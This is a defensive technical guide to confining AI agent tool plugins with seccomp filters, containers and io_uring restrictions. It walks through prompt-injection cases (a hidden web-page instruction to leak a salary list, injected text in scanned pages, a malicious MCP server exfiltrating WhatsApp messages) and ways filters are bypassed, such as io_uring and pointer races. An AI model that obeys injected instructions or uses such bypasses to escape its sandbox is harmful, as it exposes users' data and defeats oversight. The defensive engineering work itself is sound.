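# Sandboxing agent tool plugins with seccomp and containers

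## What a tool plugin does when it runs

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition, under which an AI agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. A tool plugin is a program that the agent calls to do something outside the model, such as searching a database or converting a file. Most plugins are ordinary software that opens files, starts other programs and uses the network with the rights of the user's account, whether or not the task needs them.

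Sandboxing a plugin means running it so that the operating system blocks any action outside a stated set. Two common ways to do this on Linux are seccomp, a kernel facility that filters a program's requests to the operating system, and containers, which give a group of processes a restricted view of the machine. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), lists seccomp among the mechanisms for isolating each tool.

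### From a tool call to a process

Many agents reach their plugins through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. An MCP server is a program that offers tools under this protocol. The AI application that the user runs is the host, which creates one client to connect to each server, according to MCP's *Architecture overview*. Some servers run remotely on another company's machines, where the user has no control over the operating system, so seccomp and containers on the user's own machine can confine only local servers.

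A local server usually starts as a subprocess of the client. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, one line of JSON (a text format for structured data) per message. The client first asks for the list of tools and gets back their names, descriptions and argument schemas, which the host passes to the model. To call a tool, the model produces a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The host parses this request, and the client writes a `tools/call` message to the server's input. The server runs the tool and writes the result to its output, and the host adds the result to the model's next input.

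The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls this arrangement "model-controlled", meaning the model can invoke a tool without a person choosing it, although the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse. The model only produces text, and the process that acts on that text opens any files and contacts any hosts.

A process is a running program together with its memory, its user identity and its table of open files. A server process normally takes its user identity from the client, so the Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* tell client developers to warn users that servers run with the client's privileges. The launcher determines what else the process receives. By default, ExMCP, an Elixir library, passes a new server only a small set of environment variables (named text values that a process gets when it starts), plus any that the developer lists.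 It can also be set to pass on the parent process's whole environment. A plugin that converts documents would then also receive the user's cloud password, if the user had stored it in one of those variables.

One server can offer several tools, and it usually keeps running between calls. The kernel treats it as a single process, so any restriction on it has to permit everything that any of its tools needs. The contents of a document from an earlier call may also still be in its memory during a later one. Both are reasons to give a risky tool its own server.

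### System calls

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It alone has full control of the hardware, and it manages memory, disks, network devices and processes. An ordinary process can do arithmetic and rearrange data in its own memory without help. For nearly everything else, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Ubuntu's *syscalls* manual page defines the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

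To make any system call, a program puts the call's number and up to six arguments into processor registers, then executes a special instruction. The processor switches to kernel code, which looks up the number, checks whether the process is allowed to perform the operation, and either performs it or returns an error. Programmers rarely write these steps themselves. They call a C library function, usually a thin wrapper, whose name may differ from that of the underlying system call. On current systems, for example, the library function `open` makes the system call `openat`.

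When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small integer that identifies the open file in later requests. Pipes (one-way channels between processes) and network connections have descriptors too. By convention, descriptor 0 is standard input, 1 is standard output and 2 is the stream for error messages. Linux checks ordinary file permissions when a process opens a file, so a process that holds a descriptor can keep reading even if it could no longer open the same file by name. A child process inherits its parent's descriptors, except those the parent has marked to close when a new program loads, so a parent that leaves a descriptor unmarked can give the child access to a file the child has no permission to open.

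Pirch and colleagues point out that almost every attempt to read stored data on such a system goes through one call, `read`. The exception is memory mapping, in which a process calls `mmap` once to make a file appear in its memory, then reads it like any other memory. Even then, the process needs system calls to open and map the file. System calls are an attractive place for a control because a plugin must make one before it can access a file or a network, whatever language it is written in and however its author hides its purpose.

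### The document converter

One example is a plugin that turns scanned documents into text. Its only tool takes a file path and a language code from a short fixed list, for instance `/work/in/lease.pdf` and `de`. The plugin opens the document and starts a helper program, which extracts any embedded text and renders the remaining pages as images. The plugin sends those images to a text-recognition service over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, with an API key (a secret string that identifies the paying customer). It then writes the combined text to one new file and reports the file's name to the agent.

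On a typical Linux machine, these steps mainly use the following system calls. The exact set varies with the processor, the C library and the programming language.

| Step | Main system calls | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The client starts the converter | `pipe2`, `clone`, `dup2`, `execve` | The client makes pipes and a new process; the child attaches the pipes as descriptors 0 and 1 and loads the converter |
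| The converter loads its libraries | `openat`, `read`, `mmap`, `mprotect`, `close` | Library code enters memory |
| It receives the tool call | `read` | One line arrives on descriptor 0 |
| It opens the document | `openat`, `fstat` | The kernel returns a descriptor and the file's size and type |
| It runs the extractor | `pipe2`, `clone`, `dup2`, `execve`, `read`, `wait4` | The extractor gets the document as its input and returns text and images through a pipe |
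| It looks up the service's address | `openat`, `socket`, `connect`, `sendto`, `recvfrom` | The converter reads the resolver's settings and queries a name server |
| It sends the page images | `socket`, `connect`, `getrandom`, `write`, `read` | An encrypted exchange takes place with the service |
| It saves the text | `openat`, `write`, `close` | A new file appears |
| It answers the client | `write` | One line leaves on descriptor 1 |

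The table leaves out two steps that matter for security. If the API key arrives in an environment variable, the kernel copies it into the converter's memory when the program loads, and the converter then reads it without a system call. The converter also encrypts the page images in its own memory before passing them to `write`, so nothing in the call shows whether the data is a page of the lease or a copy of some other file.

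The converter's permissions, in plain words, are these. It may:

1. read the one document that the call names, provided it lies in `/work/in`, and the program, library, settings and certificate files that it needs in order to run;
2. start one program, the extractor `/opt/convert/extract`, which may read that document and its own program and library files, and return results through a pipe, but may not use the network or start another program;
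3. look up the name `ocr.example.com` and connect to that host by HTTPS on port 443, to send it page images, the language code and the API key, none of which may go anywhere else;
4. create one new text file in `/work/out`, without changing, renaming or deleting any existing file;
5. read tool calls from its standard input, write answers to its standard output and write log lines to its error stream.

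It may do nothing else. A policy of this form, which denies everything it does not name, is an allowlist.

Without a sandbox, the converter can also read the user's private login keys and mail, overwrite the user's files and connect to any address the machine can reach. The protocol does not prevent this. Its security guidance only recommends that clients run servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges, and the NSA cites a statement in the protocol's documentation that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

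A list of permitted system calls closes only part of this gap. The table doesn't include `listen`, which a process needs to accept network connections, or `mount`, which attaches a file system, so a rule can forbid both outright. But it does include `openat`, which can open the user's login keys as well as the lease. Clauses 1, 3 and 4 depend on file names and host names, so they need other controls.

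### Malicious plugins, flawed plugins and steered agents

The permission statement can fail to hold, or can hold and still not protect the user, in three different situations.

The plugin may be malicious, either because its author wrote it to do harm or because somebody tampered with it on the way to the user. Pirch and colleagues cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which in February 2026 documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. (A skill is a package of instructions for an agent, and can include programs.) MCP's guidance describes an attacker who puts a malicious payload inside the server itself, and another who hides a harmful start-up command in the client's configuration, where it runs before the first tool call. A malicious converter might translate leases correctly and also copy the user's login keys to its author.

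A plugin written in good faith may also have a flaw that hostile data can exploit. NSA describes open-source MCP agents that passed on tool parameters for execution without sanitizing them, which let attackers run arbitrary commands through a legitimate interface. It also lists CVE-2025-49596, a vulnerability in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers under development. Before version 0.14.1, crafted messages could make MCP Inspector run an attacker's code. The converter's weak spot is probably the extractor, since document formats are complicated and their parsers have a long record of memory errors. An attacker could use a malformed PDF to corrupt the extractor's memory and take over its process. If the converter built its helper's command line as a string for a shell, an attacker could more easily run a command by placing it after a semicolon in a file name.

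In the remaining situation, every program works as intended, but the agent makes a harmful request. The usual cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a tool's output, and the model follows that text as an instruction. Suppose `/work/in` holds a list of salaries as well as the lease, and the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to convert the salary list and paste the result into a public reply. The agent calls the converter with a valid path and language code. The converter opens the file, runs the extractor, contacts the recognition service and writes one text file, all of which its permissions allow.

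The converter can also carry the injection. If a scanned page contains an instruction to the agent in pale grey print, a correct converter transcribes it, and the instruction enters the model's context as part of the tool's result. Pirch and colleagues think that making language models resist such manipulation is infeasible for the foreseeable future. They treat the model as an untrusted user of the system, much as an operating system has to stay secure even when someone deceives its user.

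An unexpected system call, one that the plugin does not make in its ordinary work, is a good sign that the plugin is malicious or that an attacker has exploited a flaw in it, because harmful code often needs calls that the plugin's legitimate work does not. For example, an exploited extractor that tries to open a network connection has to call `socket`, which an extractor has no reason to use. The kernel can refuse the call, and the refusal gives the operator evidence of a possible compromise. The sign is less reliable against a malicious author, who can keep to the calls in the table and connect to a different address, or can make the harmful calls look like part of the plugin's normal work from the start.

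The sign hardly applies when an injected request steers the agent, because converting the salary list and converting the lease produce the same kinds of system calls in the same order, with only the file name differing. If the injected request named a file outside `/work/in`, a restriction on files could stop it, but no restriction on the converter can stop it from converting a permitted document that the user didn't mean.

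These situations can also occur together. NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to a client that already used a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it after its second use with one that manipulated the client into exposing the user's messages without notice or approval. The trusted server did its ordinary job and the malicious one only had to return text, so a system-call filter on either process would probably have had nothing to block.

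### Seccomp before agents

Andrea Arcangeli devised seccomp in 2005 so that people could rent out their computers' idle time and run strangers' calculations safely, and the Linux developers accepted it the same year. In its original form, now called strict mode, a process could only `read` and `write` on descriptors it already had, return from a signal handler and exit. The kernel killed it if it made any other system call. The document converter could not open its document under this rule, and few programs of the time could work within it. In 2009 Linus Torvalds doubted that anybody used seccomp. It became more widely used after Linux 3.5, released in 2012, let a process supply a filter, a small program that the kernel runs at each system call. Google's Chrome browser put filters around its Flash plugin and then around the processes that render web pages, the remote-login program OpenSSH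 adopted them the same year, and Docker later applied a default filter to its containers. Tracker, the GNOME desktop's file indexer, does work similar to the converter's. It runs its media parsers under a seccomp filter because a hostile file can exploit a flaw in them before the user has opened anything.

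## How a seccomp filter decides and what it cannot see

Before the kernel carries out a system call, it runs the process's seccomp filter on a short record of the call. The filter returns a number that determines what the kernel does with the call. A filter can enforce rules only about what the record contains, and the record leaves out file names and network destinations.

### One system call, step by step

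Seccomp filters use the instruction set of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which dates from 1992 and was first used to select packets from heavy network traffic. Filtering system calls is similar, since both involve testing a few values in a small block of memory. A BPF program can load a value, do simple arithmetic, compare, jump forward and return a result. Kerrisk (2023), in *System Programming for Linux Containers*, explains that the lack of backward jumps guarantees that every filter finishes, and that the kernel checks each program before accepting it. A filter can have up to 4,096 instructions. Linux now also has a richer language, extended BPF, but seccomp still uses the original, now called classic BPF.

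Suppose a malformed PDF has given an attacker control of the converter's extractor, and the attacker's code calls `socket` to reach the network. Two filters apply to the extractor, a broad one from the container software and a narrower one from the program that launched the converter. The kernel fills in a 64-byte record named `struct seccomp_data`:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `nr` | 32 bits | The number of the system call |
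| `arch` | 32 bits | A code for the processor architecture whose calling rules the program used |
| `instruction_pointer` | 64 bits | The address of the machine instruction that made the call |
| `args[0]` to `args[5]` | 64 bits each | The contents of the six argument registers |

The kernel then runs both filters on this record, starting with the newer one. Each filter returns a 32-bit value, in which the upper half names an action and the lower half can carry extra data, such as an error number. According to the manual page *seccomp(2)*, the kernel runs all the filters even when an earlier one has already returned an order to kill the process. It then applies the action that stands highest in this list:

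| Action, in order of precedence | Effect |
|---|---|
| `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_PROCESS` | The kernel ends the whole process without carrying out the call |
| `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_THREAD` | The kernel ends only the thread that made the call |
| `SECCOMP_RET_TRAP` | The kernel skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle |
| `SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO` | The kernel skips the call and returns the error number that the filter chose |
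| `SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF` | The kernel passes the call to a supervisor, a trusted process that decides what happens |
| `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` | The kernel notifies a tracer, a process such as a debugger that controls this one |
| `SECCOMP_RET_LOG` | The kernel logs the call and carries it out |
| `SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW` | The kernel carries out the call |

If the container's filter returns `ALLOW` for `socket` and the launcher's filter returns `ERRNO`, the extractor gets an error instead of a socket. `ALLOW` has the lowest precedence, so a call runs without further conditions only if every filter returns `ALLOW`.

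Killing the process stops an attacker's code at once. Returning an error lets a legitimate program continue if the profile's author forgot to allow an unimportant call, but it also lets hostile code try something else. Killing only one thread, a single line of execution within the process, is rarely wise. The remaining threads share memory with it and, according to *seccomp(2)*, are likely to be left in an inconsistent state.

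A filter can return `USER_NOTIF` to refer a system call to a supervisor process, or `TRACE` to refer it to a tracer. If the supervisor or tracer isn't attached, the kernel denies the call and the program gets the error `ENOSYS`, which normally means that the kernel doesn't implement the call. If a filter returns an action that the kernel doesn't recognise, current kernels kill the process.

### Installing a filter for good

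A process installs a filter on itself, usually just before it loads the program the filter is meant to confine. The kernel accepts the filter only if the process has a powerful administrative right, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, or has set the `no_new_privs` attribute.

This condition exists because some programs, such as `sudo`, run with administrator rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Many of these programs call `setuid` early on to give up those rights. An attacker could install a filter that makes `setuid` report success without running, then start such a program, which would keep its full rights but continue as if it had dropped them. With `no_new_privs` set, the kernel ignores the marks on a program file that would grant it extra rights. A process can't clear the attribute, and its children inherit it. So a converter started this way can't become the administrator by running `sudo`,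 regardless of the filter.

Child processes inherit the filters, which remain in force when a process loads a new program with `execve`. A confined plugin therefore can't escape its restrictions by starting a helper. The kernel has no operation for removing a filter, because hostile code would use it. Kerrisk describes installing a filter as a declaration of distrust in the code that runs afterwards. That code can add more filters if the existing ones allow `seccomp` or `prctl`, but a new filter can't permit a call that an older one refuses.

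A filter normally covers only the thread that installs it and any threads or processes that thread later creates. A program that already has several threads must set the `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_TSYNC` flag to apply the same filters to the others. If the launcher installs the filter before it loads the converter, the converter always runs under the filter.

Under the permission statement, the converter may start one program and the extractor may start none. But the converter's filter must allow `execve`, and the extractor inherits that filter. A stricter filter added in the child process just before the extractor loads would also have to allow `execve`, or the extractor could not load. A filter cannot allow the call once and then refuse it because, as Kerrisk notes, it keeps no state between calls. The extractor can solve this problem by installing a final filter after it starts and before it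 opens the document. If the extractor cannot be changed, a different mechanism has to restrict which programs it may run.

### Three calls of the converter on x86-64

In a typical run on x86-64, the common 64-bit PC architecture, the converter makes these three calls to contact the recognition service and open the lease. The addresses are examples.

| Field | `socket` | `openat` | `connect` |
|---|---|---|---|
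| `nr` | 41 | 257 | 42 |
| `arch` | `0xC000003E` | `0xC000003E` | `0xC000003E` |
| `args[0]` | 2, for IPv4 | -100, for the current directory | 7, the socket's descriptor |
| `args[1]` | 1, for a stream connection | `0x55d0c1a2f6b0`, where the path begins | `0x7ffe4a10c3d0`, where the destination begins |
| `args[2]` | 0, for the default protocol | 0, for reading only | 16, the length of the destination structure |

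Every filter should check the architecture first. A 64-bit PC can usually also run programs that use the older 32-bit calling rules, under which the same numbers stand for different calls. Number 5, for instance, is `fstat` for a 64-bit program and `open` for a 32-bit one. A filter that permitted number 5 without checking `arch` would appear to allow only queries about a file's size, but would also let a program open files. The converter's filter loads `arch` and kills the process unless the value is `0xC000003E`.

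On x86-64, a system call variant called x32 has the same `arch` value as ordinary calls and differs only in setting one high bit, `0x40000000`, in the call number. A filter that lists forbidden numbers must also check for that bit, but an allowlist needs no special rule because numbers with the bit set aren't on the list.

The filter can usefully restrict `socket` because the call's first argument is a plain number that names the address family (the kind of network). The converter needs 2 (IPv4) and perhaps 10 (IPv6), and the filter can refuse all others. Some C libraries also open sockets of other families during a name lookup, to talk to local services or the kernel, so the author should test the rule before relying on it. Docker's default profile uses the same kind of check to refuse `socket` for `AF_ALG`, the kernel's cryptographic interface, because of the vulnerability CVE-2026-31431.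 On some older architectures it also refuses `socketcall`, which covers many network operations and would let a program bypass the check.

A filter can mishandle even a plain numeric argument. The record holds each argument in 64 bits, which BPF loads 32 at a time. The kernel treats the address family as a 32-bit value and ignores the upper half of the register, but a filter can read that half. If a rule refuses one harmful family by comparing all 64 bits, a program can evade it by setting bits in the upper half. *seccomp(2)* recommends allowlists partly for this reason, since an allowlist refuses values in an unexpected form.

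The second argument to `openat` is a pointer, the address in the converter's memory where the text `/work/in/lease.pdf` begins. The filter receives the address but can't read the text, so the record could be exactly the same if the converter opened the user's login keys instead.

The filter can test the flags in the third argument, which say how the program wants to open the file. Kerrisk describes an example filter that kills a process if it tries to create a file and returns an error if it tries to open one for writing. For the converter, the filter could allow opening a file to read it, and allow opening one to write only with both `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL`, which together make the call fail if the file already exists. It would also have to refuse `O_TRUNC`, which can empty an existing file. If the filter also refused the calls that rename, delete or shorten files, it would enforce much of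 clause 4 of the permission statement, which forbids the converter to change an existing file. It could not keep the new file in `/work/out`, and because a filter can't count, it could not limit the converter to one file per call.

**`connect`.** The address family, port and numerical network address are in a structure that the second argument points to, and the filter cannot follow the pointer. It can test the socket's descriptor number and the length of the structure, which is 16 bytes for any IPv4 destination. It therefore has to allow `connect` or refuse it altogether. Even a filter that could read the structure would not find the name `ocr.example.com`, because the converter has already resolved it to a numerical address.

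### Why filters may not follow pointers

Even if the filter could read the path, its decision would not be safe. Suppose the filter read the converter's memory, found `/work/in/lease.pdf` and approved the call. The kernel would then read the path again to open the file. A second thread of the converter shares the same memory and could replace the path between the two reads, so the kernel would open a file that the filter had never checked. This is a check-to-use race, or TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that such races were common in earlier frameworks for intercepting system calls. Seccomp avoids them by letting a filter test only the register values, which another thread can't change once the call has entered the kernel.

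This rule has become more limiting as Linux has changed. Several newer system calls take their flags in a structure, so that developers can add fields later without creating another call. These include `openat2`, a successor to `openat`, and `clone3`, which creates processes. When a program calls `openat2`, the filter can check the pointer and the structure's size, but not whether the call would read a file or create one. With `clone3`, it can't distinguish a request for an ordinary new process from one that also asks for a new namespace, a separate view of some part of the system. The filter's author can refuse such calls with `ENOSYS`. A library written to cope with older kernels will then often fall back on `openat` or `clone`, which take their flags in registers, where the filter can check them.

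In 2020, Kees Cook, a kernel developer who works on seccomp, proposed a partial remedy in which the kernel would copy the structure once and both the filter and the system call would use that copy. *Seccomp and deep argument inspection* (Edge, 2020) reports the discussion that followed. The structures grow over time, so a filter may receive a version its author didn't know about. The BPF maintainer ruled out adding instructions to classic BPF. Cook did not want to move seccomp to extended BPF because it was still changing quickly and he wanted "absolutely zero surprises" in this part of the kernel. Linus Torvalds refused to consider following further pointers inside the structures. Cook's plan would not have let filters inspect paths in any case.

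The plan drew support, but the kernel documentation still says that filters may not follow pointers. Sarai later developed the idea in the slides *seccomp and pointers*, adding the copied structure to the end of `seccomp_data`. Sarai calls parts of the design "very hand-wavy" and leaves open how the kernel should check a filter in advance when the length of the data varies from call to call.

Passing the call to a supervisor doesn't remove the race by itself. If the supervisor reads the arguments and then tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads them again. Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp*, proposed in May that the kernel bind a copy of the arguments to the call, which suggests that supervisors still had no general way to avoid the race.

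### The exact guarantee

If any attached filter returns `ERRNO`, `TRAP` or a kill action for a system call, the kernel does not carry out the call. This applies to the thread that has the filter, every process and thread it later creates, and every program they load, until they exit. It applies whatever language the program is written in, even if an attacker controls the program completely.

The guarantee depends on the kernel being correct, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in an allowed call may gain control of the kernel, where filters don't apply. The filter must also check the architecture, since otherwise its system call numbers may refer to different calls than its author intended. If the filter passes a call to a supervisor or tracer, the outcome depends on that process. The filter also guarantees nothing about the calls it allows.

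Sources disagree about whether a sandboxed process can still use tracing to bypass the filter. The Linux kernel documentation warns that the kernel doesn't run the filter again after notifying a tracer, so a sandboxed process that can trace another might swap a permitted call for a forbidden one and escape. The *seccomp(2)* manual page limits this warning to kernels before Linux 4.8, released in 2016, and Docker likewise blocks `ptrace`, the tracing call, only on those older kernels. The manual's account appears to be current. The converter has no reason to trace anything, so its filter can refuse `ptrace` on any kernel.

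The kernel documentation also states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes seccomp as a way to reduce the kernel code a program can reach, and as a tool for sandbox developers. Linux has roughly 400 system calls, by Kerrisk's count, and most programs need only a small fraction of them. Any of the rest could contain a flaw that an attacker could use against the kernel, so blocking them is worthwhile even when the filter can't check which file or destination a call involves. The documentation refers developers to other mechanisms, including Linux security modules, for rules about what a program may do with its data. These modules check an operation after the kernel has identified the file or address involved.

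### Harm that needs no forbidden call

A malicious converter can use `openat`, `read`, `socket`, `connect` and `write` to send the user's login keys to its author. The filter allows all of these calls because the converter needs them for its ordinary work.

Files opened before the filter took effect also stay available, even if the filter refuses `openat`. These include files the converter inherited from its launcher. One process can also send an open descriptor to another through a local socket. The filter can test a descriptor's number, but the number doesn't identify the file, and a process can usually assign the same number to another file. A careful launcher therefore closes every file the plugin doesn't need before starting it.

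The same property can be useful. If a launcher opens the lease itself and passes only the descriptor, it doesn't need to let the extractor open documents by name. Seccomp's original strict mode worked this way.

Another process may also do the forbidden work for the plugin. Many desktop and server programs accept requests through local sockets. If the converter can connect to a service that starts programs or reads files for its clients, it can ask that service to do so. The kernel checks the resulting system calls against the service's own filters, if it has any, and the converter's record contains only a connection and some data. The address-family test helps because most such services use the local family `AF_UNIX`, which a filter can block entirely. If the converter needs `AF_UNIX` for one harmless service, the filter can't distinguish that service from the others, because the socket's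 path is behind a pointer that the filter can't follow.

The agent is another such process, since an instruction hidden in the converter's output may lead the model to make a harmful request through a different tool. A filter on the converter does not restrict what that other tool does.

### Operations submitted through io_uring

The io_uring interface, added to Linux in 2019 to make input and output faster, lets a process get the kernel to open files and make connections without calling `openat` or `connect`. The process first calls `io_uring_setup`, which creates two queues in memory that it shares with the kernel. It writes requests into the submission queue, each with an operation code and arguments, and then usually calls `io_uring_enter` to tell the kernel that requests are waiting. The kernel carries them out and puts the results in the completion queue. A single system call can start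 many operations, which saves the time of entering the kernel separately for each.

For each `io_uring_enter` call, a seccomp filter receives the queue's descriptor, the number of requests and a few flags. The requests themselves are in shared memory, which the filter can't read. Even if it could, the process might change a request after the check. In one mode, a kernel thread polls the queue for requests, so the process may not need a system call to submit them. A filter that forbids `socket` but permits io_uring therefore doesn't stop the process from creating sockets.

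In 2020, according to Edge, the developer Jann Horn warned that io_uring was gaining support for more and more system calls, including `openat2`, `connect` and `sendmsg`, and that software using seccomp might need a way to keep io_uring from allowing "access to almost everything else". Cook had assumed from the name that the interface dealt only with input and output.

Docker and containerd block io_uring completely by default. Docker's default profile refuses `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter` and `io_uring_register`. Docker's stated reason is that attackers could use security vulnerabilities in io_uring to break out of containers. containerd, a program that manages containers for Docker and other systems, removed the same three calls from its default allowlist in version 2.0, citing the many kernel exploits linked to the interface. Seccomp's inability to check individual io_uring operations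 was a separate reason for the block.

Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, wanted to give administrators another choice. In January, he acknowledged in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026) that the interface "doesn't work with seccomp" and suggested a list of forbidden operations for each process. In February, he asked Torvalds to accept a more capable version, described in Axboe's *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support* (2026). Thorsten Leemhuis, who follows kernel development, noted that the change went into Linux 7.0.

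The new filters are also classic BPF programs, but the kernel runs them on each io_uring operation, after copying the operation's arguments into its own memory. The process can't alter that copy, so the kernel uses the same values the filter checked, which prevents the check-to-use race. According to the manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, each filter covers one kind of operation and returns zero to refuse it or any other number to permit it. A filter for creating sockets receives the address family, type and protocol, and one for opening files receives the flags, including those of `openat2`, which seccomp can't read.

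A launcher can register these filters for a whole process, under the same `no_new_privs` condition as seccomp. They apply to every queue the process creates afterward, and child processes inherit them and can't remove them. Another flag blocks every kind of operation that has no filter, which turns the set of filters into an allowlist.

A later patch by Shouvik Kar lets a filter test connections too, by exposing the address family and, for IPv4 and IPv6, the port and numerical address. The merge message in the Linux kernel (2026) lists this among the changes for version 7.2. With this change, a BPF filter can restrict where a program connects through io_uring, but a seccomp filter still can't restrict the destination of an ordinary `connect`.

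The filters do not receive file paths. They can use the `openat2` flags to require that a path stay within a certain directory, but they do not receive the directory the process chose. The filter record has fields for the arguments of only a few operations, and for the others a filter can check little beyond the kind of operation. The filters can permit or refuse an operation, but they can't kill the process or pass the decision to a supervisor. Registering a filter does not affect a queue that already exists, so a launcher must also make sure that the plugin doesn't inherit one.

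According to the manual, registration fails if a filter expects more data about an operation than the running kernel version supplies. A launcher that tries to restrict connections on Linux 7.0 should therefore get an error, and it must then either block io_uring altogether or refuse to start the plugin. Otherwise, the plugin would run without the restriction.

The new filters also do nothing about vulnerabilities in io_uring itself, which Docker and containerd gave as their reason for blocking it. A seccomp profile doesn't create these filters, so container software has to add support for them before its users benefit. The converter can do all its work with ordinary system calls, so its filter should refuse all three io_uring calls.

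### The cost of filtering

A filter adds some work to the system calls it allows as well as those it refuses. *seccomp(2)* says that each additional filter increases evaluation time, but neither it nor the kernel documentation gives measurements for any kernel version or workload.

The limits on filter size allow a rough upper estimate of filtering time. All the filters on a thread can contain at most 32,768 instructions together, and because BPF can't jump backwards, each instruction runs at most once per system call. If a processor executes a billion of these instructions a second, the worst case is about 33 microseconds per call. A more ordinary filter that runs 200 instructions would take about 0.2 microseconds. If the converter made 10,000 system calls for one document, that filter would add about 2 milliseconds, much less than the time needed to render pages and wait for a remote service.

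The kernel can often skip running the filter. A comment in its source code, shown in the Woboq code browser, describes a cache that stores filter actions by architecture and call number. If a filter always allows `read`, whatever the arguments, the kernel can look up that action instead. It still has to run the filter for calls such as `socket`, where the decision depends on an argument. Filtering slows a plugin most when it makes many very short system calls, for example by writing a large file a few bytes at a time. The only reliable way to measure the slowdown is to time the plugin with and without its filter on the kernel where it will run.

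## Building the list of allowed system calls

Writing a seccomp profile for a plugin means deciding which of several hundred system calls the plugin needs. Most containers use a general list that the container software's developers wrote to suit almost any program. A list for one plugin can be much shorter, but it has to include every call the plugin will ever legitimately make.

### Docker's default profile

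Docker's default seccomp profile is an allowlist, and a program that makes a system call outside it gets a permission error. Docker says the profile disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls, and describes it as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". The count is approximate, and Docker's table of significant blocked calls has 55 entries, although the profile blocks a few of them, such as `clone`, only with certain arguments.

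Some of the blocked calls act on things that all containers on a machine share. `settimeofday` would change the host's clock, and `keyctl` accesses the kernel's key store, which Linux does not divide between containers. `init_module` loads code into the kernel, and `kexec_load` prepares a different kernel to run in its place. `perf_event_open`, a profiling call, could leak information about the host. Docker blocks `open_by_handle_at` because it caused an old container breakout. Docker also blocks several calls because they are obsolete.

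Many of these calls also require a capability, one of the separate rights into which Linux divides the administrator's power. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Docker container gets 14 of 38 capabilities by default. The kernel would therefore refuse `mount` to most containers even without a filter. But `unshare`, which creates namespaces, needs no capability to create one for user identities. The exploit for CVE-2022-0185, a kernel vulnerability, needed `unshare`, and Docker's filter would have blocked it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* (2023).

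Giving a container extra capabilities can also loosen its filter. When the container starts, containerd builds its default profile and adds calls to match the container's capabilities. With `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, it adds 23 calls, including `mount`, `bpf`, `setns` and `unshare`, and lets `clone` create new namespaces. With `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, it adds `pidfd_getfd`, which copies an open descriptor out of another process. An operator who adds a capability to fix one error may permit many unrelated calls. The converter needs no capabilities, so its operator can remove all of them.

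Default profiles also differ between products. The profile in Google's copy of the containerd source for Container-Optimized OS permits `clock_adjtime`, which Docker blocks. It also lets a container open `AF_ALG` sockets, which Docker now blocks.

Docker recommends against changing its default profile. That is sensible advice for a program whose behaviour nobody has studied, particularly because a custom profile replaces the default instead of adding to it, so someone who starts from a blank file can permit a call that Docker deliberately blocked. A custom list is better suited to a plugin with one fixed task, because the plugin's author can find out what it does.

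### When Kubernetes applies a profile

Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, groups them into pods and has three settings for their seccomp profile. `RuntimeDefault` applies the default profile of the container software on the machine where the pod runs. `Localhost` applies a profile file that the operator has stored on that machine, and `Unconfined` applies no filter. A container with no setting of its own inherits the pod's.

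If neither the container nor the pod has a seccomp profile set, the container normally runs without a filter. An operator can change this with the `SeccompDefault` option, described in the Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-2413*. The option belongs to the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages containers on each machine, so the same pod can run with a filter on one machine and without one on another. A plugin's author should therefore always set the profile explicitly.

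A `Localhost` profile fails closed, so the container doesn't start if the profile file is missing. By contrast, Kubernetes 1.36 still always runs containers with the `privileged` setting unconfined, even though the setting gives them extensive rights over their host, and a profile can't be applied to them.

### Recording calls during test runs

The simplest way to find out which system calls a plugin needs is to run it and record them. `strace` prints every system call a process makes. A profile can also use the action `SCMP_ACT_LOG`, which writes a call to the system log and then allows it. Datadog Security Labs suggests Inspektor Gadget, which automates the recording for containers.

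A trace contains only the system calls a program made during the test. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers who had used seccomp before an hour each to write a filter for the same 115-line C program. The program checks whether a port on a remote server is open and logs the result. Six developers produced a working filter, and their lists ranged from 9 to 27 calls. Two of the six left out `exit_group`, which the program uses when it stops after an error. One missed `rename` because the program renames its log only after the file reaches a certain size, and the trace ended before that happened.

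Two developers made the opposite mistake and copied every call in the trace into the list. Their filters allowed 15 calls that the program didn't need, including the one that starts other programs. One of them had asked ChatGPT to write the filter, and ChatGPT's first version allowed every call by default. Seven people are too few to represent developers in general, as Alhindi and Hallett say, but the results varied widely for such a short program.

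Traces made with `strace` tend to be too long because recording begins before the program loads. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) compared `strace` with a new recorder that begins at the program's entry point. On the test suites of nine servers, including nginx, Redis and PostgreSQL, the new recorder produced shorter lists. All nine servers then completed the same tests under filters built from those lists. The tests exercised about 79% of the servers' code on average, so they don't show whether the filters allow calls that only the remaining code makes.

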